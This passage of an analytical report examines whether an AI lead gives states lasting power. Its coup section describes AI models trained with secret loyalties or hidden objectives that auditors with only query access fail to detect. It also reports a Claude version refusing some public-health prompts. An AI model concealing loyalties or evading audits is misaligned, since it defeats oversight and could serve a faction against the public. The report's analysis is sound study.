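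Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The simulations support this best when AI progress reinforces itself. In that case, strong denial prevents about a quarter of hundredfold gaps if it starts very early. Without that feedback, strong denial that starts at a fivefold gap works almost as well as strong denial that starts earlier, and strength matters more than timing.

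The model also assumes that the policies cost the follower nothing and that the leader does not retaliate. Today, the leading country imposes chip controls on its rival. A follower with a fifth of the leader's income would need to control something the leader could not buy or make elsewhere.

### If some work still needs people

In the main version of the model, AI can replace people in all work. Total labour is H + ηA, where H is the number of human workers, A is the number of AI workers, and η is how many people one AI worker can replace. Sytsma lets η range from 1 to 16. The upper figure assumes that an AI system works about four times as many hours as a person on a 40-hour week and does up to four times as much work per hour.

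An appendix relaxes this. If a is the number of AI workers per person, effective labour per person becomes

(1 + (ηa)^ε)^(1/ε), with ε = (σ − 1)/σ

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between AI and people. Sytsma finds that a decisive advantage remains possible. Extra AI adds less while people still do much of the work, but this brake disappears as AI comes to dominate. The appendix works this out algebraically and does not repeat the simulations.

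The brake disappears only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between AI and people, is above 1. Suppose a leader has 100 AI workers per person, a follower has 10, and η is 1. If AI and people are perfect substitutes, the leader has about nine times as much effective labour as the follower. If σ is 2, it has about seven times as much. If σ is 0.5, it has only 9 per cent more, because both countries are short of the work that only people can do.

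Jones and Tonetti think the elasticity of substitution between tasks is well below 1, so the tasks left to people are weak links for the whole economy, like those that held back software releases. But AI can learn these tasks too, and growth in their model explodes once it has taken over the last of them. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will speed up only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. An earlier RAND report, *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), found a similar pattern. Growth was at least 25 percentage points higher by 2045 in economies where AI agents made up 90 per cent or more of the research workforce, and the gains were much smaller where they made up less.

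Both Davidson's argument and Sytsma's therefore depend heavily on the assumption of full replacement. That assumption may well come true eventually, but until it does, a country with ten times as much AI as its rival could have an economy only slightly larger.

### Telling a temporary lead from a lasting one

Sytsma advises governments to watch how strong each feedback is, because the size of the lead alone does not show whether it will last. The most important feedback is the effect of AI on its own development. METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic for its report *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR found that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed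 about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure. AISI's *Technical primer* points out that progress could slow down or speed up from here.

This is strong evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but λx measures whether a lead over a rival grows. If Chinese laboratories get the same speed-up nine months later, they stay nine months behind. Nine months of progress at double speed equal 18 months at the old speed, so the gap in capability would widen, but it would stop widening if progress stopped accelerating. An observer therefore needs to know both the speed of progress and how many months behind the follower is.

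*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes two ways to measure that delay. The calendar lag is the time since the leader first reached the follower's present capability. The catch-up time is how long the leader could stop work and still be ahead. A follower that copies well might be nine months behind by the calendar but need only four to catch up. Catch-up time is the better guide to diffusion, though it is harder to observe because leaders seldom stop. In Sytsma's ranges, even the fastest diffusion takes more than two years to halve a technology gap. If followers in AI can catch up within months, those ranges are too favourable to the leader, at least for AI models. Factories and production methods may spread more slowly.

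Evidence on the gap between American and Chinese models was mixed in late 2026. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reported in October that the best Chinese models were only 3 per cent behind on benchmark scores, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. The estimate of a lag of up to nine months came a month later. Both reports may be right, because a small gap in scores can still take months to close. Tom's Hardware linked the possible widening to tighter American rules on renting chips abroad and to better defences against distillation, in which one laboratory trains its model on another's output. If the gap does widen for those reasons, Davidson's strongest objection becomes somewhat weaker, because governments and companies would have shown that they can slow copying.

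If laboratories with few users keep matching those with hundreds of millions, learning from use is weak and will not reinforce a lead. The hardware feedback depends on how much of their extra income countries put into data centres. Sytsma's range for μ corresponds to spending between 0.3 and 10 per cent of GDP a year. World spending on cloud computing in 2025 was close to the bottom of that range, and the top would resemble a wartime mobilisation.

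National income would show most clearly whether an AI lead was producing a lasting economic divergence, but not for the first year or two, when a lasting divergence and a temporary lead would look much the same. After that, the leader's growth would keep rising above its rival's for years if the divergence was lasting, but would fade if the rival caught up by adopting the same technology. Earlier signs are mostly inside companies. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that its rate of progress had not changed apart from a single jump. The acceleration became clear only when METR included models that Anthropic had not released.

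## From superior strength to control over people and governments

A state whose economy or military had surpassed every rival's would still have to get people to do what it wanted. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished taking something by force from making someone hand it over, which depends on what that person decides.

An air force can destroy a bridge whatever the bridge's owner decides. To deter an invasion, a state needs its neighbour to believe a threat and not attack, which the neighbour can do without admitting that it ever planned to. Schelling coined the word "compellence" for threats that aim to make someone act, for example by withdrawing an army. Compellence is usually harder than deterrence, because the target has to give in publicly by some deadline. Governing needs the most cooperation, because millions of people have to pay taxes, go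 to work and report crimes every day, nearly always with no soldier present.

Schelling also stressed that a threat needs a promise attached, because a target that expects to suffer either way has no reason to comply. Let r be the probability that it suffers if it refuses, s the probability that it suffers even if it complies, P the harm, and L the value of what it would give up. It gives in only if

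(r − s) × P > L

Suppose P is 100, L is 20, r is 0.9 and s is 0.1. The left side is 80, which is more than L, so the target gives in. If the target instead thinks that surrender will invite more demands, s might be 0.8. The left side is then 10, which is less than L, so the target holds out. Superior AI could raise P and r, but an overwhelmingly strong state can also make new demands easily, which raises s.

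The political scientist Todd Sechser made a similar argument about powerful states in *Goliath's Curse* (2010). *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), which he wrote with Matthew Fuhrmann, examined 210 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001. Threats by nuclear powers succeeded about 20 per cent of the time and threats by other states about 32 per cent. These figures give little support to the idea that overwhelming force makes others obey. They don't show that nuclear weapons weaken a threat, because nuclear powers may have made harder demands.

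### How often the stronger side loses

Andrew Mack's *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975) argues that strong states lose to weaker opponents because they have less at stake. The weaker side is often fighting for its existence, while the stronger one could lose the war and carry on much as before. The stronger side's voters and politicians therefore tire of the war first, and the weaker side can win by lasting until they do, as North Vietnam did without having to defeat the American army.

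In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), Ivan Arreguín-Toft examined wars from 1800 to 1998 in which one side was at least ten times as strong as the other, measured by its number of soldiers multiplied by its population. The stronger side won about 71 per cent of these wars overall, but its share of victories fell from 88 per cent in the first half of the nineteenth century to 45 per cent after 1950.

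Arreguín-Toft doubted that unequal stakes could explain this, partly because strong states often convince themselves that a small war is vital. He looked at strategy instead. A direct strategy attacks the enemy's armed forces, and an indirect one, such as guerrilla warfare, attacks the enemy's will to fight. The stronger side won 76 per cent of the time when both sides used the same kind of strategy, but the weaker side won 63 per cent of the time when they used different kinds.

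These percentages cover only wars, so they don't measure how often a strong state can impose its will. Weak states that expect a crushing defeat often give in without fighting. The measure of strength also leaves out technology, where an AI lead would show up.

In *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson examined 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005 and blamed technology for part of the decline. Nineteenth-century soldiers lived off the land and had to deal with the people around them. Mechanised armies bring their supplies and stay in their vehicles, so they learn less about who is fighting them. They then punish the wrong people, which raises s in Schelling's terms.

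### Would AI have won in Afghanistan and Iraq?

American-led forces drove the Taliban from Kabul about five weeks after the bombing began in 2001, and in 2003 they took Baghdad in three weeks. Weisiger argues that the United States then failed to impose its preferred form of government on either country for reasons other than a lack of military capacity. The claim that it failed fits Afghanistan better than Iraq, which still holds elections under the constitution it adopted in 2005.

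AI could have helped with some of what went wrong. Software that combined phone records, informants' reports and drone video might have told insurgents from farmers more reliably, which is the weakness Lyall and Wilson identified. It could have translated for every patrol and found the "ghost soldiers" whose pay Afghan commanders were pocketing. Drones in place of patrols would have saved American lives, and by Mack's reasoning that would have let Washington stay longer. But for about eighteen months before the final weeks of the withdrawal in 2021, the United States lost no soldiers in combat in Afghanistan, and it left anyway. (The Taliban were holding their fire because Washington had agreed to go.)

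AI could have done much less about the Taliban's refuge in Pakistan, or about Afghans' expectation that the foreigners would leave and the Taliban would stay. In August 2021 the Afghan government had about 300,000 soldiers and police on paper, several times the Taliban's strength, but many of them stopped fighting. Weisiger's claim therefore holds up well if AI only gives the same army better tools, but much less well if AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, because the Afghan government fell for lack of people willing to serve it.

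### The 2026 campaign in Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran's Nuclear Program* lists the four military objectives President Trump announced: to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, destroy its missiles and the sites that produce them, weaken the armed groups it sponsors abroad, and annihilate its navy. He also hoped the regime would fall from within. The administration also spoke at times of "unconditional surrender", according to FDD's Long War Journal (2026).

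AI's best-documented contribution was to targeting. The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies, puts intelligence from many sources on one map, marks possible targets and ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike them. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before it existed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

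Anthropic's Claude has supplied Maven's language-model features. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the US command for the Middle East used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. The Soufan Center (2026) notes that the details are not public, and that the command used Claude hours after the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over terms of use. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that AI tools cut work that used to take hours or days to seconds, and that people made every final decision to shoot. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* points out that he did not name the tools.

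The public record supports the claim that AI helped a smaller staff pick targets faster. It doesn't show how many of those targets the United States would have missed without Claude, which Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes as one part of a much larger system. The record also leaves AI's part in mistakes unclear. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that a strike on a primary school in Minab killed over 170 people, most of them pupils, and that American investigators found the United States responsible. That finding doesn't establish whether Maven or Claude helped select the school as a target.

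The campaign did enormous damage, though officials and intelligence agencies disagreed about how much. The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) said that in 38 days US forces had destroyed 150 warships, most of Iran's ballistic missiles and launchers, and more than 85 per cent of its defence industry. In May a US official told reporters that Iran still had about 75 per cent of its mobile launchers and 70 per cent of its missiles, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Trump had said that 18 or 19 per cent of the missiles remained.

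Part of the confusion may come from treating fewer launches as proof of fewer missiles. Iran's missile attacks had fallen 90 per cent by 10 March, but the official said that Iran had since reopened almost all its underground stores, so the bombing had apparently trapped many missiles without destroying them. The Cipher Brief points out that satellites, drones and AI cannot establish from a distance what survived underground, a limit that also applies to the 70 per cent estimate.

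| Aim | Result |
|---|---|
| Annihilate the navy | Largely met, but Iran still attacks shipping |
| Destroy missiles and production | Heavy damage to industry; the share of missiles left is in dispute |
| Weaken armed groups abroad | In May Cooper said that Iran was sending them nothing |
| Prevent a nuclear weapon | Unresolved; inspectors cannot locate the enriched uranium |
| Regime change from within | Not met |
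| Unconditional surrender | Not met |

Cooper made his claim about the armed groups in Senate testimony, as the War Department reported. In November, UN inspectors could not verify the location and condition of the uranium, 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Before the war failed to topple the regime, American intelligence analysts had judged that neither a short war nor a long one was likely to do so, as Fortune (2026) reported in March.

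Washington had the most success with aims that force could achieve without Iran's consent, and got little where it needed Iran to do something. *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) describes Washington's shift by August from sustained bombing to an economic siege. *Trump's 'no war, no peace' strategy on Iran has run its course* (Al-Sharif) puts the cost at a projected 7.6 per cent fall in output in 2026 for Iran and $48.3 billion so far for the United States, with Iran's terms unchanged.

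Iran is attempting compellence of its own. It has restricted the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil, and on 4 December its top security official said the strait would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions. Commercial traffic in November was about 65 per cent below its pre-war level, according to Newsweek's *Trump's "status quo" with Iran is an admission of defeat* (2026). In July, *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026) argued that Iran was dictating the terms of the peace. That looks too strong, since five months later Iran had won neither its terms nor an end to the blockade. Iran has at least said what it wants, whereas Trump now says he needs no deal, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. If Tehran believes him, it has little reason to think concessions would end the blockade, so r − s is close to zero.

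The campaign shows that selecting targets about ten times faster, if that figure is right, did not make Iran submit sooner. People who expect AI to be decisive can fairly object that this was a test of early-2026 models helping human staff, in a war where the United States chose not to invade and nobody tried to govern Iran.

### Soldiers and workers who can refuse

Iran's own history supports a more worrying argument about AI. In autumn 1978 strikes by oil workers cut the country's output by more than half, and in February 1979 the army's commanders declared themselves neutral. The Shah's government fell the same day, despite its large, well-equipped army. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) that major non-violent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded 53 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for violent ones, and they gave much of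 the credit to soldiers and officials who changed sides.

Refusal also protects democracies. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to parliament, many of them deliberately acted slowly. Enough lawmakers got inside to vote the decree down within hours. Davidson described this check in *Tom Davidson*, an interview with Gultasli for the European Center for Populism Studies. Soldiers must refuse illegal orders, and officials can question or delay orders that look doubtful. An AI workforce that its owner had built for complete obedience would not refuse, question or delay orders.

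Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar developed the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In outline, it runs:

1. Anyone who seizes or keeps power needs many other people to cooperate, and those people can refuse.
2. AI will become able to do the work of those people, including soldiers.
3. Whoever controls the AI can make it loyal to them, openly or in secret.
4. A few people could have AI far better than anything available to those who would stop them.
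5. Therefore a small group could take power without wide support.

The group might be the leaders of an AI company, a faction of officers, or an elected head of government who replaces officials with loyal AI. A secret loyalty is a hidden instruction or trained tendency to serve one person. AI systems that help build their successors could pass it on.

A coup needs armed people or armed robots, so software alone is not enough, and armies have few robots that can hold a building. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that plotters would not need to automate a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. But a few battalions are enough only if the rest of the army does not resist, and the plotters must then run the country. Until robots are common, the need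 for armed force is a strong reason to doubt that a company could seize power, but a weaker reason to doubt that a president could, because a president's officials and police already take orders from the top.

Rivals within the state, such as courts, legislatures, regional governments and other agencies, could also use AI to uncover a plot or organise against it, so the argument depends heavily on the fourth premise. Davidson told Gultasli that during very rapid AI progress, companies might keep their best systems for their own research, leaving perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand people in control of them. A head of government could also order agencies to use only systems that answer to the executive.

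The AI might not obey, either. Suppose a coup needs ten commanders, and each will go along with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that all ten go along is about 11 per cent. If copies of one model fill all ten posts, they will probably all respond the same way, and the chance is closer to 80 per cent. The same uniformity could also stop a coup, because a model trained to refuse such orders would refuse in every post. Whether AI makes a coup easier therefore depends heavily on the rules that developers write into military and government models, and on who can change them.

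Such rules would fail if an AI had a secret loyalty that nobody found. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could only query the model and had no access to its inner workings or training data, did not. Most courts and legislatures would have the same limited access as the fourth team. Plotters who rely on AI they cannot check also risk handing power to the AI.

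The coup argument is persuasive about what would follow if AI could replace the people rulers depend on. It is much less informative about when that will happen, and AI is likely to be able to replace office workers well before soldiers.

### Surveillance and persuasion

Rulers can use AI to control people long before it replaces soldiers. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 staff and 190,000 informants, together about one for every 60 inhabitants. China would need more than 20 million people to match that ratio, but AI can read messages and recognise faces without them.

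The formula for compellence shows why this matters. Suppose a citizen values joining a protest at 10 and the punishment costs 50. If the police catch 20 per cent of protesters and wrongly arrest 5 per cent of everyone else, the left side is 0.15 × 50, or 7.5, and the citizen goes. If AI raises the first figure to 60 per cent and cuts the second to 1 per cent, it is 29.5, and the citizen stays at home. The punishment is no harsher. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

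Martin Beraja and colleagues found some evidence of such an effect in *AI-tocracy* (2023). Local governments in China bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest. Such a system can still take a lot of human labour, as it did in Xinjiang. According to leaked documents, a police data platform there flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region as suspicious in one week of June 2017, and the authorities sent 15,683 of them to internment camps. The region had advertised more than 90,000 security jobs in about a year. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Party's AI* (2025) describes AI taking over much of China's online censorship, though human reviewers still handle harder cases.

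*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. A model the researchers optimised for persuasion moved opinion by about 16 percentage points on average, and by 26 among people who initially disagreed. In a follow-up on two of the models, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and they also made more false ones.

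In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was about four times the effect of video advertisements in earlier research. In Canada and Poland the shift was about 10 points.

These are large effects for a single conversation, but the participants were volunteers who agreed to talk to a machine and heard no reply from the other side. Weisiger doubts that any message, however well worded, could get people to act against their core interests. The experiments are consistent with his view, since nobody asked the participants to give up anything important. A ruler who can also stop opponents from replying has a considerable advantage over a campaign that can only make its case.

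### Control at home and control abroad

A government that wants to use AI against its own people already has most of what it needs. It has their tax records and photographs, it can order telephone companies to hand over data, and it has police in every town. It can replace doubtful officials one office at a time, and each step may look like an ordinary efficiency measure.

A government trying to control another country has to build all this while that country resists. That country can cut cables, block foreign models, arm its citizens and call on allies. Weisiger adds that people who suspect a message is an enemy's AI propaganda may resist harder, even if the message is true. Opponents of a domestic ruler can appeal to nationalism too, but much less easily.

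Control at home could still make a state more dangerous abroad. Mack argues that strong states lose when their voters and soldiers grow tired of a war. A ruler with an automated army and a closely watched population could ignore both and continue an occupation for decades, but would still have to pay for it and persuade or force the occupied population to work.

A country may also be able to control a foreign government without occupying its territory. If that government's ministries, police and army came to run on the country's AI, the supplier could threaten to switch the service off or secretly make the models loyal to itself. Secretly loyal models could give it reliable agents in every government office, which no occupier of Afghanistan ever had in Kabul. The supplier's control would last only until the client found the hidden loyalty or moved to a model it could run itself, so it would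 be strongest over countries with no computing of their own.

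## What AI companies can achieve, and what states can still make them do

A government that ran its ministries on foreign AI would usually get it from a company. A company such as OpenAI or Google might therefore be able to cut off those ministries' access, and it would not necessarily ask the US government first. Whether realists can still treat states as the main actors depends on what such companies can withhold from governments and how governments can respond.

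### What a frontier AI company has

Money is the easiest of a company's powers to measure. Segal compares the roughly $3.3 billion that the US government invested in non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private US investment in AI in 2024. Private investment would still be far larger if the comparison included defence research and used the same year for both figures.

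Companies also decide who may use their models. Segal points out that they could cut a weaker state off from models, data or computing in a dispute over taxes or content rules. A company with customers worldwide would lose little by leaving one small country, which might lose its main supplier. A threat to cut off the United States would be much less credible, because the company has its headquarters, many of its data centres and a large share of its customers there.

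AI companies get some of their power from the rules they train into a model or build around it. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but until then its general safety rules limited what public health officials could do with Claude. Segal notes that companies could set technical and safety standards that pre-empt or constrain government rules.

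Governments need information from the companies too. Pruet and colleagues compare this with the Cold War, when people working out nuclear deterrence depended on what nuclear scientists told them. But most of those scientists worked in government laboratories or on government contracts, whereas the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that governments are trying to assess.

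AI companies have no armed forces. When Iran attacked Amazon's data centres in the Emirates, Amazon could not retaliate militarily. Companies have had armies in the past, and the East India Company had about 200,000 soldiers by 1803, twice as many as the British army, according to the historian William Dalrymple. Parliament still took India away from it in 1858, after many of its soldiers had rebelled.

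### Whether companies are sovereign

The political scientist Ian Bremmer thinks that technology companies now rival states. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, he summarises his 2021 article on what he calls the "technopolar moment". He argues that a handful of companies have taken enough control over societies, economies and even national security to threaten the system of territorial states, which he dates from the 1648 Peace of Westphalia. He says these companies exercise "a form of sovereignty" over digital space, where regulators cannot reach them. A later essay, which the newsletter TEW List reproduces, extends the claim to parts of the physical world.

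Sovereignty normally means supreme authority over a territory, and a realist can answer Bremmer in three steps:

1. Everything a company owns, including its data centres, is in some state's territory.
2. That state has the courts, police and army there.
3. Therefore a company keeps its property and its freedom to operate only as long as the state lets it.

The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?* answers "not really" and quotes Bremmer's admission that the companies face constraints on their power to act.

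The realist reply is right that the state would win a physical fight, but it treats the state as one actor. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized America's steel mills to prevent a strike. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. The army could have held the mills, but the Court protected the owners from the president, and he gave the mills back.

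Bremmer's claim therefore holds best for things a state could control but has not tried to, such as the rules a chatbot follows. It is much weaker when a government cares enough to use the law. Anthropic's dealings with the US government in 2026 include examples of both.

### Choosing who could use Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could secure their software. The company did not release the model to the general public because it was much better at hacking than earlier models.

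Anthropic chose the model's recipients itself. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the company briefed senior officials from several agencies before anyone outside the company could use the model, and later gave government partners access.

Less than six weeks before the announcement, President Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. On 17 April the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met senior White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos. Around the same time, news outlets reported that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use the model, while the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying it. NASA had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's services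 weeks earlier.

Anthropic wanted defenders to have the model before attackers had anything similar, and it wanted to decide who counted as a defender. American agencies wanted the model. Both got what they wanted, but Anthropic could have refused the agencies. Britain was in an even weaker position than the United States. Its AI Security Institute tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before release, but Anthropic declined to let it do the same with Mythos 5.1.

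How much power this gave Anthropic depends on how good the model was. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that the model was much better at exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. Attackers mostly need to exploit flaws, which means writing code that uses them to break in. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, although seeing one exploited helps them decide what to repair first. The review therefore supports Anthropic's reason for holding the model back better than it supports the hope that Glasswing's recipients would gain a great deal from it.

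On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Glasswing, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Controlling access let the company influence who prepared first, but a seven-month lead leaves little time to reorganise something as large as a government.

### The Pentagon and two forbidden uses

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) described Anthropic as the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations,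 but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written for, and that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people on its own. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

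On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from defence business, or use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard the case in California, noted that these threats were hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

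The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied any interest in mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. If he was right, the two sides disagreed only about who would decide if such an operation came up, since nobody was planning one. The Pentagon had a good democratic argument, since Americans can vote out a president but not the head of Anthropic. Anthropic could answer that a seller may always decline to sell, and that "lawful" offers little protection where the law is out of date.

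Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including non-military work. Negotiations continued, and on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, his under secretary Emil Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

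### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled largely in Anthropic's favour. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, and had denied the company a fair process. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott Anthropic, but accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

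Her ruling contains the best public account of how little Anthropic could do to a model already in government hands. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, change the deployed model or shut it down. Its ban on the two uses was a contractual promise that it had no technical means of enforcing. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. They argued instead that the government could not trust the company.

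In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon's position, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude not to do things the Pentagon considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges did not doubt the company's intentions but held that the law concerns what a supplier does, whatever its reasons. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the court found it sufficient that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply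 updates.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

The majority had a point about training, because whoever trains the next model can shape what it will refuse. But that is true of every supplier, including those that replaced Anthropic. A supplier that announces its restrictions is also less dangerous than one that hides them, because the buyer can plan around restrictions it knows about.

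Neither case is over. Anthropic asked the full Washington court on 13 October to rehear the appeal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The California case was still before a separate appeals court in October (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the Washington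 ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

### What the Pentagon had to do to replace Claude

The Pentagon announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, more than a month after its own deadline. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that the military had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline). Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, said such tools are "not just plug and play" and blamed the delay on how deeply Claude was built into the Maven system.

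The technology chief of Palantir, which runs Maven, said that the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). He had an obvious interest in saying so, but both accounts can be true. The Pentagon may have lost nothing, but the replacement took more than seven months, and the Pentagon fought a war while relying on a company it had called a national security risk.

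The Pentagon did not get the unrestricted version of Claude it wanted, and Anthropic kept its restrictions but lost the Pentagon as a customer. Dahl measures power as the change one actor makes in the probability that another will do something. This measure suggests that the Pentagon had considerable power over most of Anthropic's terms, since the company dropped them when asked, but the Pentagon's threats had no visible effect on the last two.

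The Pentagon could accept that result because it had alternatives. It signed contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI during the dispute. Suppose each of n suppliers would refuse a particular demand with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that all of them refuse is

qⁿ

As an illustration, if each supplier independently has a 50 per cent chance of refusing a government, the chance that all of them refuse is 50 per cent with one supplier and about 6 per cent with four. A frontier company's power to refuse a government therefore depends heavily on whether its rivals would refuse too.

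The companies' refusals might not be independent. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. If all four companies adopted the same rule, the chance of a joint refusal would go back up to 50 per cent. Anthropic's rivals may also have asked for conditions. OpenAI's agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", although Amodei told his staff that it was theatre.

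### An accord and a set of subpoenas

On 29 September, four days after the Washington ruling, the White House and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter says in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Anthropic took part even though the Pentagon still considered it a supply chain risk. Trump met Amodei twice at the White House that week, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*.

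On 3 December the White House set the accord's first deadlines. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) lists six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) that agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The government wanted some oversight of these companies without waiting for Congress to legislate. The companies presumably preferred voluntary commitments to imposed rules. So far both sides have what they wanted, but only because nothing has yet tested the agreement. A company that hires a lenient auditor in December would meet the deadline without anybody learning much. The standards due in January matter more, because they should affect what an auditor has to check. If auditors may examine only the models a company sells,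 they will miss the models it keeps for internal use.

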